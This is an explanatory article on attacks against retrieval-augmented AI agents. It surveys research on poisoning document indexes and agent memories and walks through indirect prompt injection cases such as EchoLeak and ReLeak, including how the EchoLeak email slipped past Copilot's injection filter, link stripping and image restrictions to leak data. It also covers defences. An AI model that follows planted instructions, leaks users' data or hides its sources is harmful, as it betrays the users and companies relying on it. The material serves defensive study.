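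UpGuard, another security company, surveyed 406 ChromaDB databases that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Most seemed to be experiments with little unique data, so a count of open databases overstates how much private information is exposed. Some, though, appeared to supply working chatbots with information, including descriptions of hotels and rental apartments.

A password may not protect a vector database if the software itself has a flaw. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (May 2026) reported that attackers could run their own programs on vulnerable, internet-connected ChromaDB servers without logging in. Such an attacker may be able to read the raw index files, which are needed to recover deleted embeddings, and the stored text of every document the company hasn't deleted.

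## False documents written to be retrieved

Suppose the customer-service agent also searches the company's support mail, and a reseller wants to return products it bought two months ago. In a message to support, the reseller repeats the question customers usually ask about returns and claims that the refund period is now 90 days. The indexing program stores the message like any other, and the agent may later retrieve it and approve the refund. Security researchers use the term poisoning for adding a text to a collection so that a search returns it and the agent repeats its false claim.

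An index can also contain a wrong refund period because an employee mistyped it or because the period has changed since, as with the 2024 email giving 30 days. But nobody worded those texts to rank high in a search or to discredit the handbook. An attacker can do both and add a recent date. Showing dates to the reader nearly solved the problem of old and new versions in Murshed's tests, but here it could make things worse, because the planted text would have the newest date.

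Planted texts can also hide commands for the agent, but the ones described here only state false facts.

### Who can add text to a collection

An attacker doesn't have to break into the database. It is enough to write somewhere that the indexing program reads:

- a wiki page, which any employee or anyone with a stolen account may be able to edit
- a mailbox, support form or shared folder that accepts text from outsiders
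- a web page that the company's program crawls
- a dataset that the company downloads, which may include ready-made embeddings

A handbook that only five managers can edit is hard to poison from outside, but a support mailbox accepts text from strangers. If both feed the same index, restricting who can edit the handbook protects the agent much less, because the search ranks chunks from both together. Public sources are exposed too, and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

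Most research on attacks concerns content planted before the search takes place. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 study attacks of this kind.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, it must rank among the top-k chunks for the target question. Under the generation condition, the reader must give the attacker's answer when it receives the text. The chance of success is the product of the two:

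P(success) = P(text is in the top-k) × P(reader gives the false answer, if the text is in the top-k)

A poisoned document must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the target question ranks very high because it is as similar to the question as possible, but it contains no answer, and a persuasive false passage may not rank high enough. PoisonedRAG therefore puts a copy of the question before a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. The attacker checks whether a model that reads only this passage gives the false answer, and generates another passage if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

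The table shows what each part contributes on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia. The attacker planted five texts per question, and the reader received the top five chunks.

| Planted text | Planted share of the top five | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the false passage worked just as well when it didn't include the question. A passage on the question's exact subject may rank high enough to be retrieved even without it.

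The attacker in these tests knew the question but couldn't see the collection, the embedding model or the reader. An attacker who knows the embedding model can also adjust the text to move its embedding closer to the question's, but this made little difference to PoisonedRAG. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found that newer embedding models built on large language models resist these adjusted texts better than older ones, and that texts adjusted for one model mostly failed against another. Neither finding is much protection against an attacker who copies the question, because copying requires no adjustment.

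### PoisonedRAG and the five-text objection

Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They counted an attack as successful if that answer appeared anywhere in the reader's response. With Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of questions in Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), 99% in HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% in MS MARCO, a collection of web pages (8.8 million). With seven other readers, including GPT-4, the success rate ranged from 88 to 98%. Without the attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly.

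In a separate test, five planted texts succeeded on 94 to 100% of questions even though the collection held 21 million Wikipedia passages. The search ranks chunks by their similarity to the question, so millions of chunks on other subjects don't push a planted text down the list.

The main objection to the high success rates is that five planted texts can fill a list of five. On Natural Questions, the reader received an average of 4.8 planted chunks out of five, so it rarely had to choose between the false answer and the true one. The rates show how easily an attacker can flood a short list, but they are weak evidence of how a reader handles conflicting texts. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five chunks, the attack succeeded less often as genuine texts joined the planted ones. In a list of 20 chunks, the default maximum for OpenAI's file search tool, five planted texts would make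 up only a quarter.

The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that chose its own searches and could search repeatedly, with success rates of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. Zou and colleagues don't explain the drop. One likely reason is that the agent rewords the question, so it no longer exactly matches the copy in the planted text.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that planting five texts per question also takes more effort and is easier to notice. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question and tried it on four GPT models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, it still succeeded on 52 to 83% of questions. The objection therefore explains part of the original result, but a single false text can often lead the model to the attacker's answer even when the other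 four chunks are genuine.

Those four chunks may provide less evidence against the false document than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues checked the normal top five chunks for 50 questions and found that, for most questions, fewer than three supported the correct answer. The rest were on a related subject but didn't answer the question.

### Calling the true answer outdated

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one text per question. As in PoisonedRAG, the text starts with a copy of the question. It then describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as confirmed by newer data. The reader model still receives the genuine chunks, but the false text gives it a reason to disregard them.

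The attacker has to know both the question and the correct answer, which is easy to get if they can ask the system beforehand. They need no access to the collection, the embedding model or the reader's internals. Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the same three benchmarks, retrieved five chunks for each question, and counted a success when the system gave the attacker's answer. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84 to 98% of questions, depending on the benchmark and the GPT model.

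Retrieving more chunks weakened PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the list grew from 5 chunks to 30, probably because its dismissal of the correct answer applies to every genuine chunk, however many there are. The attack also still worked when the researchers removed key words such as "outdated" one at a time. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it can also mislead readers on related questions.

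*DenialRAG* (2026) supports this explanation. It presents another single-document attack. The researchers removed parts of the document in turn and found that its explicit denial of the correct answer was a central factor in the attack's success.

The tactic is hard to counter because honest corrections have the same form. When the company shortens its refund period, a manager may write to all staff that the 30-day period no longer applies and customers now have 14 days. An agent that ignored such messages would keep giving customers the old period. As with the forwarded email, only the source shows whether a correction is genuine.

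*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the false correction more elaborate. The planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly made it obsolete, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. The attacker knows only the target question and can add one document for it. A language model supplies the accepted answer, writes the document, and revises it if a test reader doesn't give the false answer.

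The ToxicRAG experiments used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and four small reader models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each response adopted the false claim. An attack counted as a success only if the reader hadn't made that claim before the attack. ToxicRAG succeeded on 86 to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80% from HotpotQA and 61 to 63% from MS MARCO.

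The collections were tiny, however. Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages from Natural Questions and 200 from HotpotQA, then added 100 planted documents to each. Nearly half of the Natural Questions index and a third of the HotpotQA index were therefore false. The attacker wrote only one document per question, but on average more than two of the five chunks retrieved for each question were planted. Most of these were presumably meant for other questions.

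The MS MARCO test is more realistic, with an index that contains 9,139 genuine passages and is about 1% planted documents. It also separates the two conditions. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with each attack limited to one document per question.

| Attack | Questions with a planted document in the top five | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 37% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 83% | 28% |
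| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 83% | 58% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 62% |

ToxicRAG reached the top five least often, but when it did, the reader adopted its claim about 94% of the time (0.62 / 0.66). The same calculation gives 34% for the fixed CorruptRAG template. These figures are rough because Lu and colleagues counted any planted document in the top five, including those meant for other questions.

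ToxicRAG's lead over the best older attack, 0 to 11 points depending on the test, is too small to be sure of, because its own results differed by 17 points between two experiments with what appear to be the same settings. With the same reader, it succeeded on 88% of questions from Natural Questions in the main test and 71% in the second experiment.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split a false claim between two documents that each looked harmless, leaving the model to combine them and draw the false conclusion. Larger models, which are generally better at combining evidence, were more susceptible.

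### What counts as a successful attack

The fixed CorruptRAG template succeeded on 84 to 98% of questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but on 28 to 58% in Lu and colleagues'. The two groups used different readers, questions and collections, and may have defined success differently.

Many researchers, including Zou and colleagues, count an attack as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer. Suppose the agent writes, "One message mentions 90 days, but the handbook gives 14." The customer gets the right answer, but a program that searches for "90 days" records a successful attack. When Zou and colleagues read the responses themselves, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2, so the error was small in that test. It could be larger for CorruptRAG, whose text includes both answers and so makes a response that mentions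 both more likely.

A stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the response omits the true answer, can miss successful attacks. In an example from *PURPOSE* (2026), the response endorsed the false answer as the updated one but also mentioned the true answer, so this rule missed the success. *PURPOSE* therefore uses a language model as the judge. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) also separate responses that only mention the false answer from those that endorse it, and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

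Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model that reads the retrieved documents. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested newer models with an attack that needs two planted documents to work together. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few for a reliable ranking, but newer models are clearly not immune. The design of the system around the model also has a large effect. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), results differed by up to nearly 58 percentage points between designs.

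### What re-ranking changes

Most of these experiments pass the search results straight to the reader, but many real systems first re-rank them with a model that processes the question and each chunk together. An embedding model processes the two separately, so a copy of the question at the front of a chunk can raise the chunk's score even if the rest fits poorly, but a re-ranker can detect the poor fit.

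Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured the effect with 500 questions from each of the three benchmarks and searched each benchmark's own collection. The attacker planted five texts per question. The search returned 100 candidates, and a small re-ranker chose five for the reader. Yang and colleagues had trained the re-ranker on 1,000 other examples from the same benchmark, none of them planted texts. An attack succeeded if the attacker's answer appeared in the first sentence of the response. The table shows the results for Natural Questions, with Llama-3-8B as the reader.

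| Planted texts | Success without re-ranking | Success with re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| Written to suit re-rankers | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Written to suit re-rankers, then adjusted | 82.2% | 72.2% |

Re-ranking can keep false documents from reaching the reader model. Texts from the fixed CorruptRAG template made up about 93% of the chunks the model received without re-ranking and about 1% with it. The rewritten version's share fell less because it reads more like a normal document.

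Yang and colleagues also describe adding the question to every candidate before re-ranking, so that a planted text gains no advantage from containing it. Some of the protection may come from this step, so a company that installs a re-ranker without it, or without training the re-ranker on similar documents, may get less protection.

The last two rows cover attacks that anticipate a re-ranker. For the first, Yang and colleagues had a language model write direct, confident passages that kept strictly to the question, which requires no access to the company's system. For the second, they also used the re-ranker's scores to guide changes to about 1% of the characters. With one adjusted document per question, this attack succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of MS MARCO questions. Re-ranking is therefore useful against attackers who copy older methods, but much less useful against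 those who plan for it.

### The Black-Hole Attack

Unlike all the attacks so far, the Black-Hole Attack works without guessing roughly what somebody will ask. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it plants vectors at central points in the index, where they are close to questions on many subjects. The attack relies on hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

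Suppose an index of three-dimensional vectors has one page about refunds, one about couriers and one about warranties, and an attacker adds a vector that points midway between them. One customer asks mainly about refunds but also mentions couriers and warranties. Another asks almost entirely about refunds.

| Entry | Embedding | Cosine with the mixed question (2, 1, 1) | Cosine with the refund question (5, 1, 1) |
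|---|---|---|---|
| Refund page | (1, 0, 0) | 0.816 | 0.962 |
| Courier page | (0, 1, 0) | 0.408 | 0.192 |
| Warranty page | (0, 0, 1) | 0.408 | 0.192 |
| Planted vector | (1, 1, 1) | 0.943 | 0.778 |

The planted vector ranks first for the mixed question, even though that question is mostly about refunds. A genuine page ranks above it only when the page closely matches the question.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which strengthens the effect. If embeddings are independent of each other and their average squared distance to the centre of the collection is V, the average squared distance between two of them is V + V = 2V. A typical embedding is therefore √2, or about 1.41, times as far from another random embedding as it is from the centre.

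This hardly matters in a space with few dimensions, because distances vary so much that almost every embedding has some neighbour much closer than average. With many dimensions, distances vary less around the average, and few neighbours are closer than the centre. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed data. Roughly, the effect requires the number of dimensions with substantial variation to exceed the logarithm of the number of entries. In their simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions, but could be the nearest neighbour of every point with 1,000.

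A larger collection is more likely to contain a document close to any given query, so planting vectors around one central point works less well as the index grows. Li and colleagues planted vectors around the centre of the whole collection, and these vectors took up about 30% of the top ten results. The researchers then divided each collection into more than 3,000 clusters of similar embeddings and planted vectors at the centre of each cluster. The planted vectors had little competition because genuine texts almost never have embeddings at those centres.

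The attacker in the main test could export every embedding in the database and add new entries equal to 1% of the collection. The ranges below cover three embedding models and four types of index, each tested with 3,000 questions.

| Collection | Planted share of the top ten | Questions with a planted entry in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65–81% | 87–95% |
| Natural Questions | 46–59% | 69–81% |
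| MS MARCO | 30–58% | 46–75% |

Li and colleagues also write that planted vectors appear in "roughly 80%" of top-ten results across datasets and models, but their detailed results support that figure only for HotpotQA, and mainly for one embedding model. Their headline success rate of 94.4% comes from HotpotQA too. An attack on a question counts as successful if at least one planted entry appears in the top ten, regardless of the final answer.

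One per cent is also a lot of entries, about 27,000 vectors for Natural Questions, 52,000 for HotpotQA and 88,000 for MS MARCO, whereas PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question.

The attack harmed answers less than search results, but the effect was still serious. A question-answering system was scored from 0 to 100 on how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. Its score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that need several facts. Re-ranking a longer list of candidates didn't stop the attack, because a re-ranker can only choose among the candidates it receives, and many of those were planted.

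### Why writing text is not enough

The Black-Hole Attack requires the ability to write vectors, not just text. The attacker chooses a vector and then attaches any text to it, related or not. Someone who edits a wiki page or sends an email controls only the text, and the company's embedding model computes the vector. The results above therefore don't apply to the reseller who emails a false refund period.

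Li and colleagues consider four kinds of access, all of which end with the attacker's vectors in the index:

- The attacker exports all the embeddings, as in the main test.
- The attacker exports only some of them. With a tenth of the embeddings, planted vectors still took up 62% of the top ten on HotpotQA, but only 26% on Natural Questions and 19% on MS MARCO.
- The attacker exports nothing, but knows the embedding model and uses it to embed public collections of questions. Planted vectors based on these took up more than 30% of the top ten in 10 of 14 collections. The attack was weak in the other four, where questions and documents had similar embeddings.
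- The attacker adds vectors to a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings, and waits for companies to download it. On three such datasets, the planted vectors took up 71 to 76% of the top ten.

In the first three cases, the attacker still has to insert the vectors into the company's database. An attacker with that access could often overwrite the refund page instead, though the Black-Hole Attack affects questions on every subject. Public datasets are the more worrying route, because the company adds the planted vectors itself.

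A company can prevent that attack by discarding the supplied embeddings and computing its own from the text. Li and colleagues note that re-embedding a collection with a new model removes the planted vectors, but consider it too expensive to do often. However, a company needs to do it only once for each download, and re-embedding a collection the size of the handbook costs little. For a very large dataset, it could re-embed a random sample with the supplier's stated model and compare the results with the supplied vectors. If 1% of the entries are planted, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the planted entry's vector won't match its text.

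## Planted instructions and agents that write to their own index

The reseller who wants to return old stock could claim in a message to support that the refund period is 90 days, and could also use that message to tell the agent to approve all their returns or send them other customers' order records. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that a language model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user or developer.

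A false statement can also lead to a wrong action, because an agent that retrieves the 90-day claim may approve a late refund. But the agent is then doing only what it would do if the claim were true. With a planted instruction, an attacker can request any action the agent's tools allow, even one unrelated to the customer's question.

Models are vulnerable to planted instructions because the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved chunks all reach them as text in one input. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that a model treats everything in that input as a potential instruction.

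### Instructions that wait in an index

Planted text in the index has no effect until somebody asks a question that retrieves it. That may be months later, and the person asking may never have seen the message. In an example that SecurityWeek quotes from the security company Noma, an attacker shares a document about budgets that contains hidden instructions. The attack begins when any employee later runs an ordinary search on a related subject.

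Waiting also gives the attacker many attempts. Suppose that employees ask an agent 1,000 questions a day, that the planted chunk is among the results for one question in 1,000, and that the model follows it one time in ten. The chance of success on any one question is then 1 in 10,000. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 days is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 95%

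At these rates, a false refund period would mislead roughly three people in a month. A planted instruction may need to succeed only once to send a confidential file to the attacker.

### What an agent has to lose

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, reads text from people it shouldn't trust, and can send data out. A chatbot that searches only a public handbook has no private data to leak, so the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. The customer-service agent has all three abilities, because it looks up orders, reads strangers' email and sends replies. If it can also issue refunds, an attacker can steal money as well as data.

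Permission checks don't prevent attacks that use planted instructions. When a human resources employee asks a question, the search correctly returns only documents the employee may read, but those can include both a salary file and an email from the attacker. The instructions planted in the email then take effect in a session with access to the salary file, which the attacker could never open directly.

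### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security made it leak data by sending an email:

1. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through.
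2. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal information.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put an image in its answer. The image's web address contained the most sensitive information in Copilot's input.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address, and the information in it, to the researchers' server.

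Two other safeguards should have stopped the last two steps. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. The browser loads images only from approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch any address on request. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it.

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email by itself. Displaying an image was enough to leak data, so a system can meet all three conditions of Willison's trifecta even if its developers gave it no tool for sending anything.

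To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each one. Ravia didn't know whether Copilot uses a vector index, so EchoLeak is evidence about retrieval in general rather than about embeddings.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything. But the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. Ravia gives no figures for how often that happened or how often Copilot followed the instructions. The attack could leak only what was in Copilot's input at that moment, including the chat history and the documents retrieved for the question.

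Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details in June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. Customers would have struggled to check that, because the email looked like ordinary business mail and Copilot's answer didn't mention the email.

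Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a deployed AI system. Willison disagrees, calling it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks stole data when the user clicked a link, so EchoLeak's more important advance was loading the image automatically.

### Later cases

Noma's budget example comes from its work on GeminiJack, a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. An employee's routine search could then expose emails, calendars and documents, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* adds that Google confirmed receiving the report in August and changed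 the product before Noma published its findings in December 2025.

In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), each began, like EchoLeak, with an email that stayed in the inbox until an ordinary request retrieved it. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's code environment blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026.

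Cato AI Labs knows of no real attacks using ReLeak, although *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a "campaign", which suggests that criminals were using it. As with EchoLeak, researchers showed that data theft was possible in a widely used product, and Microsoft closed the routes they had found. The first ReLeak fix came 16 months after the EchoLeak fix, yet the ReLeak attacks started in the same way as EchoLeak. This suggests that Microsoft had blocked particular routes for getting data out without stopping the model from following instructions in retrieved mail.

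### When an agent saves what it reads

Agents can also add their own entries to an index. Many agents save notes, such as a user's preferences or a summary of what happened, at the end of a task and search them at the start of later tasks. These notes make up the agent's memory, which is often stored in a vector index.

Suppose the agent reads the reseller's message and saves the note "Resellers have 90 days to return products." Unless the program also saves the source, nothing in the note shows that the claim came from an outsider. The agent may retrieve the note next week as if it were company policy. If an employee deletes the reseller's message, the note stays in memory. Comparing the source documents with the index won't reveal the note, because no source document contains that sentence.

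A planted instruction can do more damage if the agent saves it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a user preference might leak every invoice from then on.

"Memory and context poisoning" is the sixth entry, ASI06, in OWASP's separate top-ten list for agents. It covers false knowledge and hidden triggers planted in document indexes, saved memories or the model's current input, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* distinguishes this from ordinary prompt injection, which it says "resets when the session ends". The distinction is less clear for an agent that searches email, because the reseller's message stays in the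 mailbox after the session ends and the next search can return it, even if the agent has no memory of its own.

### Early experiments and InjecMEM

Experiments on memory poisoning have gradually given the attacker less access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker added malicious records directly to the database and optimized a trigger phrase to retrieve them. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs no database access. The attacker sends ordinary-looking queries with added text that leads the agent to save misleading reasoning, and shortens that text over several queries. Other users' later questions can retrieve the saved reasoning. The attack requires the attacker and victims to share one memory, so giving each user a separate memory would block it.

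*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2026) reduced the attack to a single message. One part of the message covers the target subject broadly, so that later questions on that subject retrieve it. The other part is a short string that makes the model give a fixed answer chosen by the attacker. The researchers filled the memory with conversations on 19 subjects, added one malicious message, continued adding harmless conversations on other subjects, and then asked about the target subject.

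| Memory system | Message retrieved | Attacker's answer, if retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which correspond to PoisonedRAG's two conditions. Retrieval became less reliable over time. MemoryOS retrieved the message for about 61% of the first questions on the subject but only 35% over the first 50.

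Tian and colleagues could find the string only with the weights of the model that would read it, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The string never worked on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, but it worked on 75.6% of retrievals with a retrained copy of the 7-billion version. Joining strings for three different models produced one that worked on all three. Companies that build on popular downloadable models are therefore more exposed than those whose model is secret.

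InjecMEM also works best if the memory keeps the original text, because rewriting can destroy the string. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack on memories that save only selected information, and reports that it survives paraphrasing. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes the Zombie Agents attack because it requires the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which a simple duplicate check would prevent.

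### Planting a memory through a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document that the user asks an assistant to read. The attacker can't see the assistant's memory or the model's weights, and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker aims to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain address.

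A language model wrote the planted text and revised it after failed attempts, until the researchers had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. They tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory, with documents that included news articles, legal filings and code. In 500, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or conversations, and in 200 it was meant to change what an agent did with its tools. The table covers these 200, with the assistant deciding for itself what to save.

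| Model | False memory saved | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed mainly in what they saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few of these memories and often refused explicitly, but when the researchers placed false memories in its store, it acted on most of those it retrieved. Retrieval fell to 13–18% for unrelated tasks. A second language model chose which memories to retrieve in these tests, so the retrieval figures don't measure embedding search.

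Success rates for the separate stages can overstate the overall risk. GPT-5.4's three rates multiply to 79%, but when Pulipaka and colleagues measured complete attacks, the success rate on related tasks ranged from 3 to 66% across the models. For false memories about preferences and conversations, the success rate ranged from 41 to 74%.

The software around the model also affects the results. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false memories about preferences when the test imitated OpenAI's setup, but fewer when it imitated Anthropic's or Google's. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.5's rate for tool-related memories fell from 91.5% to 46.5%.

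The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so these results show that real products are vulnerable but don't measure how often a typical attack would work.

### How the memory system changes the outcome

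In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues gave agents longer sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added malicious instructions to one tool result during the first task. They counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later tasks, when the instructions could reach it only through memory. The agents used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, which Murshed had tested with outdated facts. The results reported here are for instructions that a language model had improved by trial and error for each system.

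| Memory system | Instructions saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |

Graphiti saved the instructions every time but retrieved them least often. It stores a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts extracted from that record, which can omit the instructions. Mem0 extracts facts before saving, so some of the instructions never entered its memory. A-MEM searches whole session notes, and Memora can follow links from a fact back to the original record, so both often returned the planted text. Dash, Ge and colleagues similarly found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that agents designed to save and retrieve more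 were easier to exploit.

Planted instructions can also multiply. An agent that retrieves and follows them may save a note about the finished task, which creates a second entry with the same instructions. In A-MEM, 50% of the retrievals that contained planted text included both an original entry and a later copy, and another 13% included only copies, so deleting the original entries would leave many of these retrievals poisoned. Several matching notes can also make the instructions look like an established practice.

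The attack is weaker when the memory already holds a lot of other material. In another test, Yang and colleagues mixed the four kinds of task and first loaded the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. The attack then affected at most 5% of later tasks, and Letta's rate fell to zero. But in Memora, where 5% of tasks were affected, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences.

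### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants, mostly for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts from 31 companies that attempted this, based on a review of links in email over 60 days. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

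Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. The attempts came through links that users clicked, not through a document index. Still, they show that ordinary businesses see commercial value in changing what an assistant remembers, and there are free tools for making the buttons.

Researchers have found more serious flaws in products. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the security company Varonis had combined malicious links with memory poisoning to make Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, called CoSnitch.

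OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a flaw Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a developer downloads a software project, the agent suggests installing the packages the project needs. If the developer agrees, a malicious package can change the agent's saved memory and settings, which then affect its work on other projects, even after the computer restarts.

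This attack needs more than a planted sentence, because the developer has to approve the installation of a package. Once installed, the package can often run its own code and do other damage. The memory was especially valuable to an attacker because it was in the system prompt, where developers put their own rules. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, which closed the route Cisco had found.

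## Defences against poisoned documents

A company can defend against the reseller's false message at four points: before the message enters the index, when the search ranks it, when the reader uses it, and after somebody notices a wrong answer. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) counts 47 studies on poisoning, prompt injection and source tracing. No program can tell from a plausible sentence alone that it is false, so each defence relies on another clue, such as who wrote the text or whether other documents agree with it.

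### Checking text before it enters the index

Screening new text can catch planted instructions but is nearly useless against false statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a filter on an agent memory filled with chat logs rather than documents. The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained words typical of attacks. Karunanidhi then added 360 false statements, such as a wrong number of Spotify playlists, which a language model had written in one attempt. The filter let them all through. They made up 1.2% of the memory, yet the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

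A company can instead check a text's provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. One way is to keep a list of approved documents with a hash of each, and use only files that match. Yingyan He (2026) tested this on UK building regulations in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. With five false passages planted for each of 150 questions, the undefended system gave the attacker's value for 33 of the questions. A filter based on the list withheld every passage from an unlisted document, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions in the main configuration.

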